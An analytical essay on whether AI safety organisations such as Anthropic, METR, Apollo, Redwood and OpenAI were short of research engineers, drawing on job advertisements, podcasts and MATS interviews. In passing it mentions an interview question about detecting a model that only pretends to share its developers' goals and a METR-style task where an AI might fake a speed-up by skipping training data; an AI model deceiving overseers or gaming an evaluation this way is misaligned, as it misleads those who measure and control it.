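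Anthropic's engineers had at least worked on this code as it grew. A new hire has to change a large system without knowing what else depends on it. Suppose a newcomer speeds up the shuffling by changing how the program numbers its files. If another program uses the old numbers to match features with text, it may stop working or, worse, keep running and show the wrong text for every feature. Codebase fluency includes finding that other program before making the change, or knowing whom to ask.

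MATS interviewed people in the field in early 2024 and learned that almost every role at a frontier lab required very good software development skills. Many developers would be lost in a codebase as large as Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's. The labs also valued good code because nearly all their work depends on software their own staff wrote, so one person's careful work makes later work easier for others.

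Employers were still concerned about this in late 2025, when they told MATS Research that new people needed to learn to navigate large production codebases (the code behind a company's products), understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and judge how long a piece of code would have to last. A fellow who starts a three-month project from scratch gets little practice at any of this, and outsiders cannot practise on a lab's private code. MATS Research's report therefore recommended having fellows contribute to a large shared codebase through pull requests. Anyone can already get similar practice by contributing to PyTorch, the library Jones suggested, though without a lab's colleagues or computing clusters.

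The late-2025 report described research taste (judgment about which experiments and directions are worth the time) as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Research taste does not come automatically with the other abilities. After eight months of building and debugging, Rahtz thought his engineering had improved a lot but his research ability had hardly improved.

### The same abilities under different titles

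METR, a small employer, divided these abilities between roles differently in its early job advertisements. Its fullest description of debugging was in the advertisement for a research scientist. Besides doing a scientist's usual work, the person had to run experiments rapidly, tell signal from noise, notice when something looked wrong, and know where in a machine-learning experiment to look for bugs. They also had to know which code could be rough and which had to be good because other people would reuse it.

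In its joint advertisement for engineers and scientists, METR put more emphasis on running evaluations. The new hire would test current models and run rapid experiments on elicitation, which means finding out how much a model's performance improves with, for example, better prompts or tools. Candidates needed either a strong publication record in machine learning or several years' experience solving hard engineering or research problems.

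The engineering lead had the most responsibility for a large system. In its advertisement for the role, METR described a platform for running a hundred AI agents at once, each working on a task inside an isolated virtual machine. The lead would design and extend the platform, manage its three engineers, and find out from the researchers what was slowing them down. METR wanted "lucid and correct" code and good judgment about when a shortcut would cause trouble later, and considered machine learning experience only a bonus.

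METR offered about $250,000 to $400,000 for the lead post, $158,000 to $365,000 for the scientist post, and at most $276,000 for the joint post. The lead was also paid to manage and hire, so that salary does not show how much METR valued codebase fluency. Counting only advertisements for research engineers would have missed two of these three posts, including the one for which METR most clearly wanted a good debugger.

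### How employers test candidates

Many hiring processes begin with a timed coding test. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024) advises candidates to practise on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, until they can reliably solve a medium-difficulty problem in under about 30 minutes. Further practice helps less and less, in the author's experience. In 2024, MATS went further and treated speed as a sign of research ability. If two people got the same score on a coding test, it considered the faster one the better Iterator, its name for a researcher who runs experiments quickly within an established research direction.

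This is reasonable for implementation speed, which is almost half of what Perez looks for. But a coding puzzle is small and has clear instructions, and the candidate can see on the website whether the answer is right. Rahtz had no such help with his program. If two candidates get the same score but one takes longer, that candidate may be slower at programming or may have spent the extra time checking, which could save a week in a real experiment.

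Take-home tasks allow more time and more realistic code, although Anthropic's models eventually passed one that it gave to candidates. Interviews vary more. Yong and Joseph, in *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* (2026), say that each organisation, and often each team within it, has its own approach. A candidate may get standard machine learning questions, or an open-ended problem such as how to detect whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Interviewers may also go through the candidate's past work and ask what they would do differently. Of all these methods, discussing past work probably reveals the most about debugging, because someone who has run a study can explain which results looked strange and what they did about them.

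In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who ran several hiring rounds for Apollo, writes that he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year and was surprised by how well he could judge candidates. He thinks it is very hard to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes, and employers usually have 3 to 10 hours of interviews to base a decision on. He advises candidates to do a project close to the job they want and publish the code, rather than spend their time on LeetCode. If two candidates have similar backgrounds and one has completed a three-month project in the right area, the employer knows much more about that person's skills, productivity and persistence.

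Some employers would rather assess candidates by watching them work. A few who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, although the candidates would produce less research. Others, possibly the same ones, complained that three-month fellowships were too short. These views are compatible if the employers want to learn different things. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone works well in a particular team, but it takes longer to find out whether someone who does well under close supervision would also do well alone.

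An invented example shows why employers want more than a test. Suppose 100 people apply and five are strong. A coding test passes four of the five and one in ten of the others, so 13 or 14 people get through, but only four are strong. If the employer then puts everyone who passed through a work trial that is right nine times out of ten, it will be left with three or four strong candidates and about one weak one. That is a much better group, but the employer has had to supervise more than a dozen people for a month and has rejected at least one strong engineer.

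According to MATS Research, the signal employers trust most is their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. Ordinary academic references help them little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". In its report, MATS Research proposed that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

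This favours people already in the field. An excellent engineer at a bank or a games company may have no reference from anyone a safety organisation knows. An employer that relies on such references will overlook some of these people and may conclude that strong engineers are scarcer than they are. Hobbhahn believes the process is mostly fair and that contacts help only a little. But he also reports that good applicants far outnumbered positions in 2023, and an employer in that situation can overlook many strong people and still fill every post.

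### Whether the tests predict good work

The best evidence for a test would be a comparison between candidates' scores and how well they later did the job. Hobbhahn's confidence comes instead from his experience as an applicant in 2022, when he reached the last stage at several organisations without getting an offer. He noticed that rejections tended to follow interviews in which he felt he had done badly, and whenever he learned who had got the job, that person seemed a clearly better fit. He and the interviewers may well have been right, but they were judging the same interviews, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the interviewers were consistent than that they could predict who would do good research.

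Employers also rarely find out when they have rejected someone who would have been excellent. Apollo will notice a weak hire within months, but it will probably never learn of a mistaken rejection, so its interviews will seem more accurate than they are. Even an employer that kept careful records could compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired, nearly all of whom did well in the tests. Because their scores are so similar, a good test may look useless.

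A fellowship programme could investigate this more easily than an employer. It could admit some applicants with middling test scores and have mentors rate everyone's work without knowing the scores. MATS's rule about equal scores would be well supported if the fastest coders also produced the most trustworthy results. If they produced the most results but not the most trustworthy ones, the rule would be selecting people like the first engineer in the table.

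It would also help to know how much skilled engineers differ from one another. Jones's argument depends on the best engineers being far more useful than good ones, because otherwise Anthropic could have hired two good ones instead. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, gave human experts eight hours to work on research-engineering tasks. That is long enough to show differences in how quickly people make progress on an unfamiliar problem, but much too short to show who would have found Rahtz's bug in a week rather than two months, or who could safely change a lab's code after six months in the job.

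## What the labs, Redwood, METR and Apollo said, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave it four years to solve the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and asked for "excellent ML researchers and engineers". Jan Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leike told Filan (2023), in the AI safety podcast episode *24*, that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year.

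Leike described the jobs at greater length to 80,000 Hours that summer. He was mainly hiring research engineers, research scientists and research managers, and expected to hire at least ten people before the end of the year. Both engineers and scientists would write code and run their own experiments, and he drew no strong distinction between the two jobs. He said good ideas would not be enough, because someone had to build and test them. Jones had made a similar case in 2021, but Leike did not say, when he listed the three jobs, that engineers were the hardest to find or the most needed.

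Leike thought that far too few people worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most of the people he was trying to hire had never worked on it, and he thought they could learn what they needed on the job. He suggested two backgrounds for an engineer: someone doing machine-learning engineering at a technology company, or someone from another science or engineering field who had spent six months reimplementing machine-learning papers. That is a much larger pool than the "aligned" engineers Jones had asked for. Leike also said it was always sad to turn down really talented people, and that a small team could not hire everyone. A team in that position has too few posts, though it may also have other shortages.

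Business Insider's *Want to get a job at OpenAI?* (2023) gave a single pay range for all three, $245,000 to $500,000 a year, so pay does not show which of them OpenAI found scarcest.

Leike expected AI to take over most of this work before long. His team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. He expected the machine-learning field as a whole to automate writing the code for experiments, running them and looking at the results, which is most of a research engineer's job. His team would have to automate the rest, which was working out which experiments would help with alignment. If machines do 99% of the tasks, each person can get through up to 100 times as much, provided that the tasks take equally long and nobody has to spend time checking the machines. Leike thought the human team would probably not grow beyond 100 people in its planned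 four years. OpenAI disbanded it before then, in May 2024, after he and Sutskever had left.

### When research problems became engineering problems

Anthropic's interpretability team made the clearest claim about engineers in these years, and its need for them grew out of a research result. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and it prevents researchers from working out what a network is doing by examining its neurons one at a time. The team's October 2023 study used sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed concepts in a small model. In a spring 2024 advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic called superposition the main obstacle to understanding language models and said it had changed from an open research question to "primarily an engineering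 challenge". Anthropic said it was interested in hiring engineers "now more than ever".

While nobody knew how to separate the concepts, an extra engineer could do little except help test more guesses. Once a method worked on a small model, the team had to make it work on a much larger one, a job it could describe in advance and divide among new people. In June 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its call for engineers might surprise anyone who knew only the team's early papers, which had needed relatively little engineering. Around the same time, a member of the team wrote that its study of Claude 3 Sonnet would have been impossible without research engineers. That is easy to believe, but the study also depended on the people who developed the method.

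In April 2024 Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) reported in *Circuits Updates* that Anthropic's interpretability team had hired ten people in 2023 and now had 17 members. They estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a neural network. The five senior engineers that Anthropic wanted to hire two months later would have increased that number by a tenth. Because so few experienced people were available, Anthropic asked for generalists who could build data pipelines, run experiments or make better use of its graphics processors. The team's existing members had come from fields including neuroscience and data visualisation.

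The team had more than doubled in about a year, so it also needed managers, and that April it called management the most important role it was hiring for. When Anthropic described engineering as "one of the major bottlenecks" in June, it probably meant that engineering was one of several.

Other Anthropic teams advertised for engineers without making such a strong case. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, which was online in April 2024, sought people to build and run experiments. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) invited researchers and engineers to help find out whether models can do things such as design biological weapons or improve themselves. By January 2026 Anthropic was advertising the Alignment Science job as "Research Engineer / Scientist". Anthropic draws no firm line between the two roles, so it would find it hard to say which it was short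 of.

Google DeepMind's safety team wanted engineers partly because of how it chose projects. Rohin Shah, who in early 2025 named people as the team's biggest bottleneck, favoured what he called "roofshots", projects whose value is fairly obvious in advance and which mostly need good execution. He thought a steady series of them would achieve more than waiting for a breakthrough. A team with a list of such projects has more use for good engineers than one still looking for an idea. None of the team's projects at the time was short of computing power. The team was also recruiting for a small group of engineers who maintained the researchers' tools.

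About ten members of Shah's team had supervised some 50 outside researchers over the previous year, and this work led to about 25 papers. The team therefore had more projects than its own staff could carry out, which is consistent with a shortage of people. It also had members who could supervise, although guiding an outsider for a few months is easier than managing an employee. Shah did not expect another public hiring round that year, so the team was probably limited by the number of posts Google had approved as well as by the number of good applicants.

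### METR's two bottlenecks

METR used the word "bottleneck" for two different shortages within about five months. The first was in December 2023, soon after it changed its name from ARC Evals, when it advertised for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer, a human-data lead and a research assistant. It called high-quality feedback on how agents behaved "a key bottleneck" to improving their performance, and the human-data lead would recruit and manage skilled contractors to supply it. The engineers would work on METR's platform for running many AI agents at once. METR told them that the work was technically fascinating and that they would deal with major governments, but it did not say that engineers were hard to find.

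METR measures AI systems, but it also wanted to improve them because it needs to know the most that a model could do. Someone else may later get more out of the same model with better instructions or further training, so a low score is not much reassurance if the agent failed because it got stuck on a trivial step. To fix such failures, METR needed people to read through what the agent had done and judge where it went wrong.

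This takes a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions on a task and a contractor needs two minutes to judge each one. A single attempt takes two hours to review, and 200 attempts take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. An engineer could build a better screen for reading the attempts, which might save some time, but someone would still have to read them. The contractors would also have to be good programmers to tell a sensible correction from a lucky one. METR therefore needed someone to find them, train them and check their judgments, which is a recruiter's and a manager's job. But METR said only that the feedback was scarce, and a good human-data lead might have been easier to hire than a good engineer.

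METR also trained some of its own researchers. Many of the research assistants it had taken on earlier that year were already full-time researchers. METR offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for any of the jobs, less than a quarter of the bonus it would offer in December 2025.

METR described the second bottleneck in a short appeal in May 2024, which Xodarap (2024) reposted on a discussion forum that June as *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*. METR had begun to develop tests of whether AI systems could do AI research. It wrote that having researchers and engineers with substantial experience of machine-learning research and development was "the main bottleneck to progress on these evaluations". No other employer made as strong a claim in these years.

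The tests mattered to METR because an AI system that can do AI research might help to build a better one, which could then do the same. New dangerous abilities might then appear faster than people could respond. METR wanted to know when a model was close enough to this point to need stronger protection, such as security that could stop a government's hackers from stealing it. It hoped eventually to have tests that tracked progress smoothly, so that new abilities would not surprise the people running them.

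Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, later explained to Wiblin why testing a model just before its release is too late. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, thieves can steal it and the company's own staff can misuse it. She wanted companies to look at their existing models before a large training run, estimate how far those were from a dangerous level, and check which safeguards would be ready in time. A pass-or-fail result is not enough for this, because companies need to know how close a model is to that level.

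Building such a scale takes experience. Suppose METR gives an AI system a program that takes 300 seconds to train a small model and asks it to make the program faster without making the trained model worse. A specialist who has done this work for years tries the same task and cuts the time to 120 seconds, a saving of 180 seconds. The AI system cuts it to 210 seconds, a saving of 90 seconds. That is half the specialist's saving, so METR gives the AI system a score of 0.5.

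Now suppose METR has no specialist, and a good general programmer sets the standard instead. The programmer gets the time down to only 200 seconds, a saving of 100 seconds. The AI system's result hasn't changed, but its score is now 0.9. If METR advises companies to tighten their security at 0.8, it will raise a false alarm about a model that is still far behind the experts.

| Who sets the standard | Time reached by that person | Saving | AI system's saving | AI system's score |
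|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 120 seconds | 180 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.5 |
| General programmer | 200 seconds | 100 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.9 |

Mistakes in the other direction are worse. If a fault makes the task impossible, every AI system will score close to zero, and METR may overlook a dangerous one. An experienced researcher is more likely to notice that the task is broken. They would also be suspicious if an AI system got the time down to 20 seconds, and would check whether the program was still using all of its training data. They can also judge whether the task resembles real research, which matters since a system that does well on textbook exercises may be no use when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

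METR was therefore describing a shortage that held back one project. It did not say that the shortage limited the rest of its work. It grouped researchers with engineers and asked both for experience in machine learning. An exceptional programmer who had never trained a model would have interested Jones in 2021 but would not have solved METR's problem.

METR's difficulty in hiring may also have come partly from being outbid. It described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity", and as a non-profit it had no shares to give. That same spring, Anthropic advertised for a *Team Manager, Interpretability* at a salary of $320,000 to $485,000 and said that equity would be a major part of total pay.

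### What Apollo and Redwood wanted

In mid-2023 Apollo, then a new organisation, announced that it was "not bottlenecked by ideas". It said it could easily run more projects in parallel if it had more people, and could absorb them into its existing teams. This is more informative than most appeals because it rules out two other explanations for slow progress, a lack of good projects and a lack of people to supervise new staff. Apollo hoped to make two to four offers for its evaluations team, which tests models, and one to three for interpretability, but said the number would depend on funding as well as on whether candidates were suitable. A lack of money, as well as a lack of engineers, could therefore have left those posts empty.

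Apollo Research did grow. Two researchers led its evaluations work in 2023. In a later advertisement for research scientists, research engineers and software engineers, Apollo named six people on the evaluations team. In a subsequent one it named eight, four of whom were not among the six, and mentioned a separate team of software engineers, who built tools for the researchers. That team had four members when Apollo advertised for it, including Rusheb Shah, who had moved from evaluations. Apollo had therefore found engineers as well as researchers, although these lists do not show how long it took or how many people had turned it down.

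By late 2025 Apollo was dividing its engineering work further. *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) sought people to run Apollo's tests of unreleased models for frontier labs, build the software for those tests and automate the process. The separate job suggests that Apollo was testing more than one or two models a year. A related post, *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops*, listed five roles to start in 2026, including research scientists and engineers who "thrive on fast empirical research cycles".

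That autumn Apollo had set an application deadline of 31 October in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, but in the post about 2026 it accepted applications for the same kind of job on a rolling basis. It may not have found enough good candidates by the deadline, or it may have wanted more people. Apollo presented the openings as part of its expansion and did not say that engineers were especially scarce.

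Redwood seems to have made no public claim in these years that engineers were scarce, although its staff may have said so in a talk or an interview. Its hiring pages are short and give few reasons. In the advertisement that describes its work on AI control, Redwood asks for at least three years' experience. It first lists thinking carefully about how AI might cause harm and analysing possible countermeasures, "through empirical methods or otherwise". On its careers page, Redwood asks technical applicants for experience in both machine learning and software engineering, and asks all applicants to communicate and collaborate well.

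In late 2021, Redwood had planned to collect ideas from researchers elsewhere and hire people to carry them out. It now wanted its technical staff to do more of the thinking as well. Its listings on the 80,000 Hours job board in May 2026 also suggest that it valued both kinds of work. Redwood offered $350,000 to $850,000 for an empirical researcher, who runs experiments, and the same for a researcher on "conceptual reasoning capabilities". None of this shows whom Redwood hired after 2022 or how long its posts stayed open.

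### Counting the claims

The table below sorts these statements by whether the employer presented engineers as its scarcest hire, one bottleneck, less of a problem than some other role, or only people it would like to hear from. Many employers named engineers together with scientists or researchers. The table includes those statements, but they are weaker evidence about engineers in particular.

| Date | Speaker | Role | Claim | Group |
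|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Apollo | Researchers and engineers | Has enough ideas, and more people would speed up the work | One bottleneck |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Researchers and engineers | Wants "excellent" people | Merely open |
| Summer 2023 | Leike, OpenAI | Research engineers, scientists and managers | Expects at least ten hires by the end of the year | Merely open |
| December 2023 | METR | Engineering lead and senior software engineer | The work is technically fascinating | Merely open |
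| December 2023 | METR | Human-data lead | Feedback on agents is "a key bottleneck" | Another role is scarcer |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, interpretability | Managers | The most important role it is hiring for | Another role is scarcer |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, interpretability | Research engineers | The main obstacle is now an engineering problem | One bottleneck |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, Alignment Science | Research engineers | Wants people to build and run experiments | Merely open |
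| May 2024 | METR | Researchers and engineers with machine-learning experience | "The main bottleneck" to tests of AI research ability | Scarcest hire, for one project |
| June 2024 | Anthropic, interpretability | Engineers | "One of the major bottlenecks" | One bottleneck |
| Early 2025 | Shah, Google DeepMind | Engineers and scientists | People are the biggest bottleneck, with engineers first in line | One bottleneck |
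| February 2025 | Heaton, Anthropic | Researchers and engineers | Invites applications | Merely open |
| Late 2025 | Apollo | Scientists, engineers and an evaluations engineer | Wants people who like fast experiments | Merely open |
| December 2025 | METR | Engineers and scientists | Offers $21,000 for a successful referral | Merely open |
| 2025 or later | Redwood Research | Technical staff | Wants people to analyse threats and countermeasures | Merely open |

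The two entries under "another role is scarcer" fit only roughly, because neither organization said the person it wanted was harder to find than an engineer. METR said feedback was scarce, and Anthropic said managers were important.

Research engineers could reasonably be called the most-cited bottleneck, since they appear in five claims from four of the six organisations, while managers and the human-data lead appear in one each. But three of those four organisations were talking about a wider group. Apollo and Google DeepMind said they needed more people, and METR said it needed anyone with enough experience of machine-learning research. Only Anthropic named engineers in particular, in two statements from the same team. The comparison also favours engineers because nearly all of the statements are about research jobs, so a shortage of security specialists or accountants would hardly show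 up in them.

The four organisations gave different reasons, and none relied on another's report of a shortage, whereas 80,000 Hours had relied on Jones's in 2022. Their statements are independent in that sense, but the people who ran these organisations had often worked together. Paul Christiano, who had described his OpenAI team as "bottlenecked" in 2020, was on the board of Redwood Research a year later, and METR began as part of an organisation he had founded. Ideas about which workers are scarce could easily spread among so few people without anyone quoting anyone else.

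The employers were also competing for many of the same people. If four of them want four engineers each and only ten suitable engineers are looking for work, six of the 16 posts will stay empty. If each employer fills only some of its posts, all four can truthfully report a shortage, but they are all reporting the same shortage of six people. If one of them offers more money and fills all its posts, only the other three will report a shortage, though the field is still six engineers short.

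Some of the appeals also reached readers several times. Within five weeks in 2023, OpenAI's search for staff appeared in its own announcement, in Crouse's (2023) news story *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, in Leike's two podcast interviews, and in Business Insider's report on one of them. METR's appeal of May 2024 appeared on its own website and then on two forums. A reader who counted mentions would have concluded that OpenAI was the employer most in need of engineers, even though it had also asked for scientists and managers.

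## Thirty-one interviews about who is needed, 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, while employers were publishing appeals like these, MATS asked people in the field privately whom they needed. Its staff held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, and promised all of them anonymity. That May, yams, Jones and colleagues published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. (The first name is a forum username, and the second belongs to Carson Jones of MATS, not Andy Jones of Anthropic.)

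MATS held the interviews to check an often-repeated claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leadership, not to ask about engineers. It concluded that the claim was partly right. The claim held for mid-sized organisations whose leaders had run out of time, though even these organisations often needed someone good with people more than someone with deep insights. Most smaller organisations already had plenty of ideas, because they had formed around a founder's vision or had found senior advisers early.

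### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorted the researchers employers wanted into three types. A Connector originates research directions by joining theory to experiment. MATS gave Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as examples. Connectors can usually design and run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theories. They take a long time to develop, because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, preferably while arguing with experts, who have little time to spare. About 18 months after the report, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and edited the report, told Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he had once asked Shlegeris how he would make more people like himself. Shlegeris had answered that he would have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology.

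Iterators run experiments quickly within an established direction. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez, and others include Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Experienced Iterators can predict how an experiment will turn out, and they know what to run next as soon as a computer is free. Even a beginner can be useful to a team with many experiments to run. Almost all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as very productive engineers.

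An Amplifier has technical understanding but is strongest at communicating or at managing people and projects. MATS named no individuals as examples, but said that most organisations that train and support researchers, including MATS itself, consist mainly of Amplifiers. Kidd, who partly sees himself as one, compares the role to that of a technical program manager in a software company, who may write little code but has to understand what the engineers are doing.

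### Why needs change with size

Interviewees at frontier labs wanted Iterators first and Amplifiers second. Their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted people experienced enough to run a series of experiments without stopping to write up each result.

Organisations with fewer than ten staff also ranked Iterators first, but put machine-learning engineers second. Most of these organisations had grown around one Connector's ideas and had little use for another Connector. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Small organisations seldom needed Amplifiers either, because money was short and the founders could usually manage a few people themselves.

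Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers before Iterators, and the need became strong at around 20. One of the report's authors later estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more people. On that estimate, a founder can just about manage a staff of nine, but an organisation of 20 needs two to four managers, including the founder. Several of these employers would have liked an Amplifier with strong research vision as well, but had noticed that people with that vision were often less willing to compromise. Their existing leaders could supply the vision, so the employers looked mainly for people who worked well with others.

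Labs are much larger, yet they put Iterators first again, which size alone doesn't explain. The same author pointed out that many organisations promote managers from within, which is easier for an employer with many staff who have been there for over a year. Labs may also have started with more managers.

Most kinds of employer wanted Iterators most, but Connectors were the rarest. MATS thought it nearly impossible to hire a Connector from outside AI safety, although few employers wanted one who didn't already have a strong record. Iterators were easier to hire from other fields, but they might need six months or more of further training. Amplifiers were plentiful elsewhere, and employers often hired them with little experience of AI safety, but too few were arriving from other fields or moving up from technical jobs to meet the demand. At growing organisations, one more Amplifier would probably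 have made the most difference.

### Is an Iterator a research engineer?

MATS did not include research engineers under that name in its ranking, so their place in it depends on whether they count as Iterators. In the discussion under the report, a co-author called research engineer "a pretty Iterator-specced role", meaning that it suits an Iterator, although its technical requirements differ from those of a research scientist. The co-author thought that MATS fellows who worked on evaluations or AI control could later become strong research engineers, and that a project that required building many of the tools would be good preparation for someone who could already program.

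But yams and colleagues ranked Iterators above machine-learning engineers at small organisations, which makes sense only if the two are different. Kidd was firmer about this when he told Haimes that an Iterator is someone with strong research taste who works within an existing paradigm, not an engineer who simply carries out a task. He had been one himself during his doctorate in quantum physics, when he found new hypotheses to test within established theories. He also mentioned applicants to Nanda's training programme, who have to come up with original hypotheses in a test that takes about ten hours, before Nanda has taught them anything.

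Kidd was responding to a worry, raised by Haimes, that the field was training the equivalent of paralegals when it needed lawyers. Haimes works with Apart Research, which runs its own fellowship, and he had met one or two former MATS fellows who had very good technical skills but were weaker than he wanted at forming a hypothesis, testing it rigorously and analysing the results. This is weak evidence about the programme, but it shows that someone can have much of what an engineer needs and still not be an Iterator in Kidd's sense.

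The table gives MATS's ranking and what it would mean for research engineers under the two extreme answers.

| Employer | MATS's ranking | If research engineers are Iterators | If research engineers are only the "machine-learning engineers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Iterators, then Amplifiers | Engineers come first | Engineers are not in the ranking |
| Fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers | Engineers come first | Engineers come second |
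| 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | Engineers come second | Engineers are not in the ranking |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors | Engineers come first | Engineers are not in the ranking |

If the first answer is right, the study strongly supports the claim that engineers were the most widely wanted hires, though not at growing organisations. It provides almost no evidence about engineers if the second is right.

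Many strong research engineers are probably Iterators, but so are many research scientists, and none of the four people MATS named is known mainly as an engineer. In the invented monitoring study, the engineer who distrusted the score of 94% was doing an Iterator's work, while someone who only kept the software running would have been a machine-learning engineer. The interviews support the claim that labs and small organisations wanted more people who could run experiments well, some of whom they would have hired as research engineers. They don't show that these employers wanted engineers more than scientists. At small organisations, engineering skill without research judgment seems to have been only the second choice.

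### Anthropic's objection

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied to yams and colleagues that not every lab team wanted Iterators most, and quoted the reasons from the team's April hiring note, which had put managers first. The team expected management capacity to limit its growth. It had also found the manager role hard to fill, because it wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's research. The note described managers as both hard to find and the likely limit on what the team could do, which few employers have said about engineers.

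The same person thought the report undervalued research engineers, without whom the Claude 3 Sonnet study would have been impossible. This is compatible with a shortage of managers. The study also required a great deal of computing power, and nobody concluded from it that computing power was the team's scarcest resource. The engineers' work was essential to a result the team had already achieved, while the hiring note was about what would stop the team from growing.

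One of the authors answered that the two sides agreed. If one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, an employer may urgently need a manager and still want many more Iterators than managers. To set up a new safety team in an existing organisation, the author would want one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators, or slightly fewer Amplifiers if some managers already worked there. MATS had to decide what mix of people to train, so it cared more about these numbers than about which hire was most urgent.

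Anthropic's own plans fit this answer fairly well. Olah and colleagues mentioned three main teams within the group of 17, or about six people per team. In *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an undated Anthropic advertisement, the group sought two managers to work alongside the technical leads of two of its teams. In June 2024 the group had more openings for senior engineers than for managers, although two months earlier it had called managers the more important hire, so a count of vacancies would have wrongly suggested that engineers mattered more.

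### Fifty Iterators and ten Amplifiers

A reader of the report wondered whether extra Iterators would soon stop being useful, since if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would probably have done most of the easy experiments. The author replied that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." This was a paraphrase of several conversations, not a hiring plan. Fifty was a large number to ask for, since Olah and colleagues thought only about that many people worldwide had full-time posts in mechanistic interpretability.

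Iterators make up about 80% of the people in that wish, but this is less conclusive evidence that they were the bottleneck than it seems. The wish implies five Iterators for each Amplifier, the lowest ratio in the paper's range of 5 to 10. The paper credits a manager with about half of a team's output. If a team of five Iterators produces five employees' worth of output, the manager accounts for 2.5 employees' worth and each Iterator for 0.5. By this accounting, one manager contributes as much as five Iterators, so the ten Amplifiers contribute as much as the fifty Iterators.

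The accounting is crude, and its author notes that a manager is worth that much only if the employer could not have taken on the extra people otherwise and can find them once the manager arrives. Which type holds the work back therefore depends on how many of each the employer can hire and how many people each manager can take on. Suppose the employer finds 20 good Iterators and three managers in a year. If each manager can take on five people, the low end of the range, only 15 of the Iterators can work properly. Another manager would put the other five to work, while another Iterator would add nothing. If each manager can take on ten, the high end, there is room for 30 Iterators, so another Iterator would help and another manager would not.

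The author's own view was that managers were the tighter limit. Each research direction could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators "if not for managerial bottlenecks and, to a lesser extent, funding constraints". The author also thought that in interpretability, a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more than 30 Iterators alone. If that is even roughly true, a team made up only of Iterators would gain little from hiring another, however many Iterators employers say they want.

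Needs can also change quickly once an employer has filled a gap. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, which was online in January 2026, the company said that the team had no open posts for research managers but was "actively growing" its numbers of research engineers and research scientists. The team may have hired or promoted the managers it lacked in 2024, and so had room for more researchers again. The advertisement still included the line "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers", which would have been poor evidence of a shortage because the team wasn't hiring any managers.

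The author had predicted that if management became a severe limit, Anthropic would make the job less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. Anthropic's later advertisement separates the two roles, with the manager working alongside a research lead who manages nobody, but it still calls for a technical background and at least two to five years of managing highly technical teams.

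### How far to trust the interviews

Anonymity seems to have helped interviewees speak candidly. Few showed much interest in hiring Connectors, although many aspiring Connectors were applying to programmes such as MATS. MATS also reported that its own initial claim about research leadership was mostly wrong outside mid-sized organisations, so it was not simply looking for confirmation.

MATS chose the interviewees, and because they are anonymous, no one else can check the choice. Kidd later described them to Haimes as 31 leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs of the time. The report by yams and colleagues also lists funders, social scientists and policy experts among them, so fewer than 31 may have been speaking as employers. MATS also left AI governance organisations out of the ranking because it was not confident that it had enough information about them.

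MATS also did not publish how many people gave each answer. Suppose eight of the interviewees worked at labs. If all eight wanted Iterators most, the ranking would be convincing, because eight coin tosses would all favour Iterators only once in 256 tries. If five wanted Iterators and three wanted Amplifiers, MATS might have published the same ranking, but eight coin tosses would favour Iterators at least that strongly 36% of the time. Several of the eight might also have worked on the same team and discussed its needs, which would make their answers weaker evidence than eight independent opinions. MATS called its second round of interviews, in late 2025, "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", which also describes the first round.

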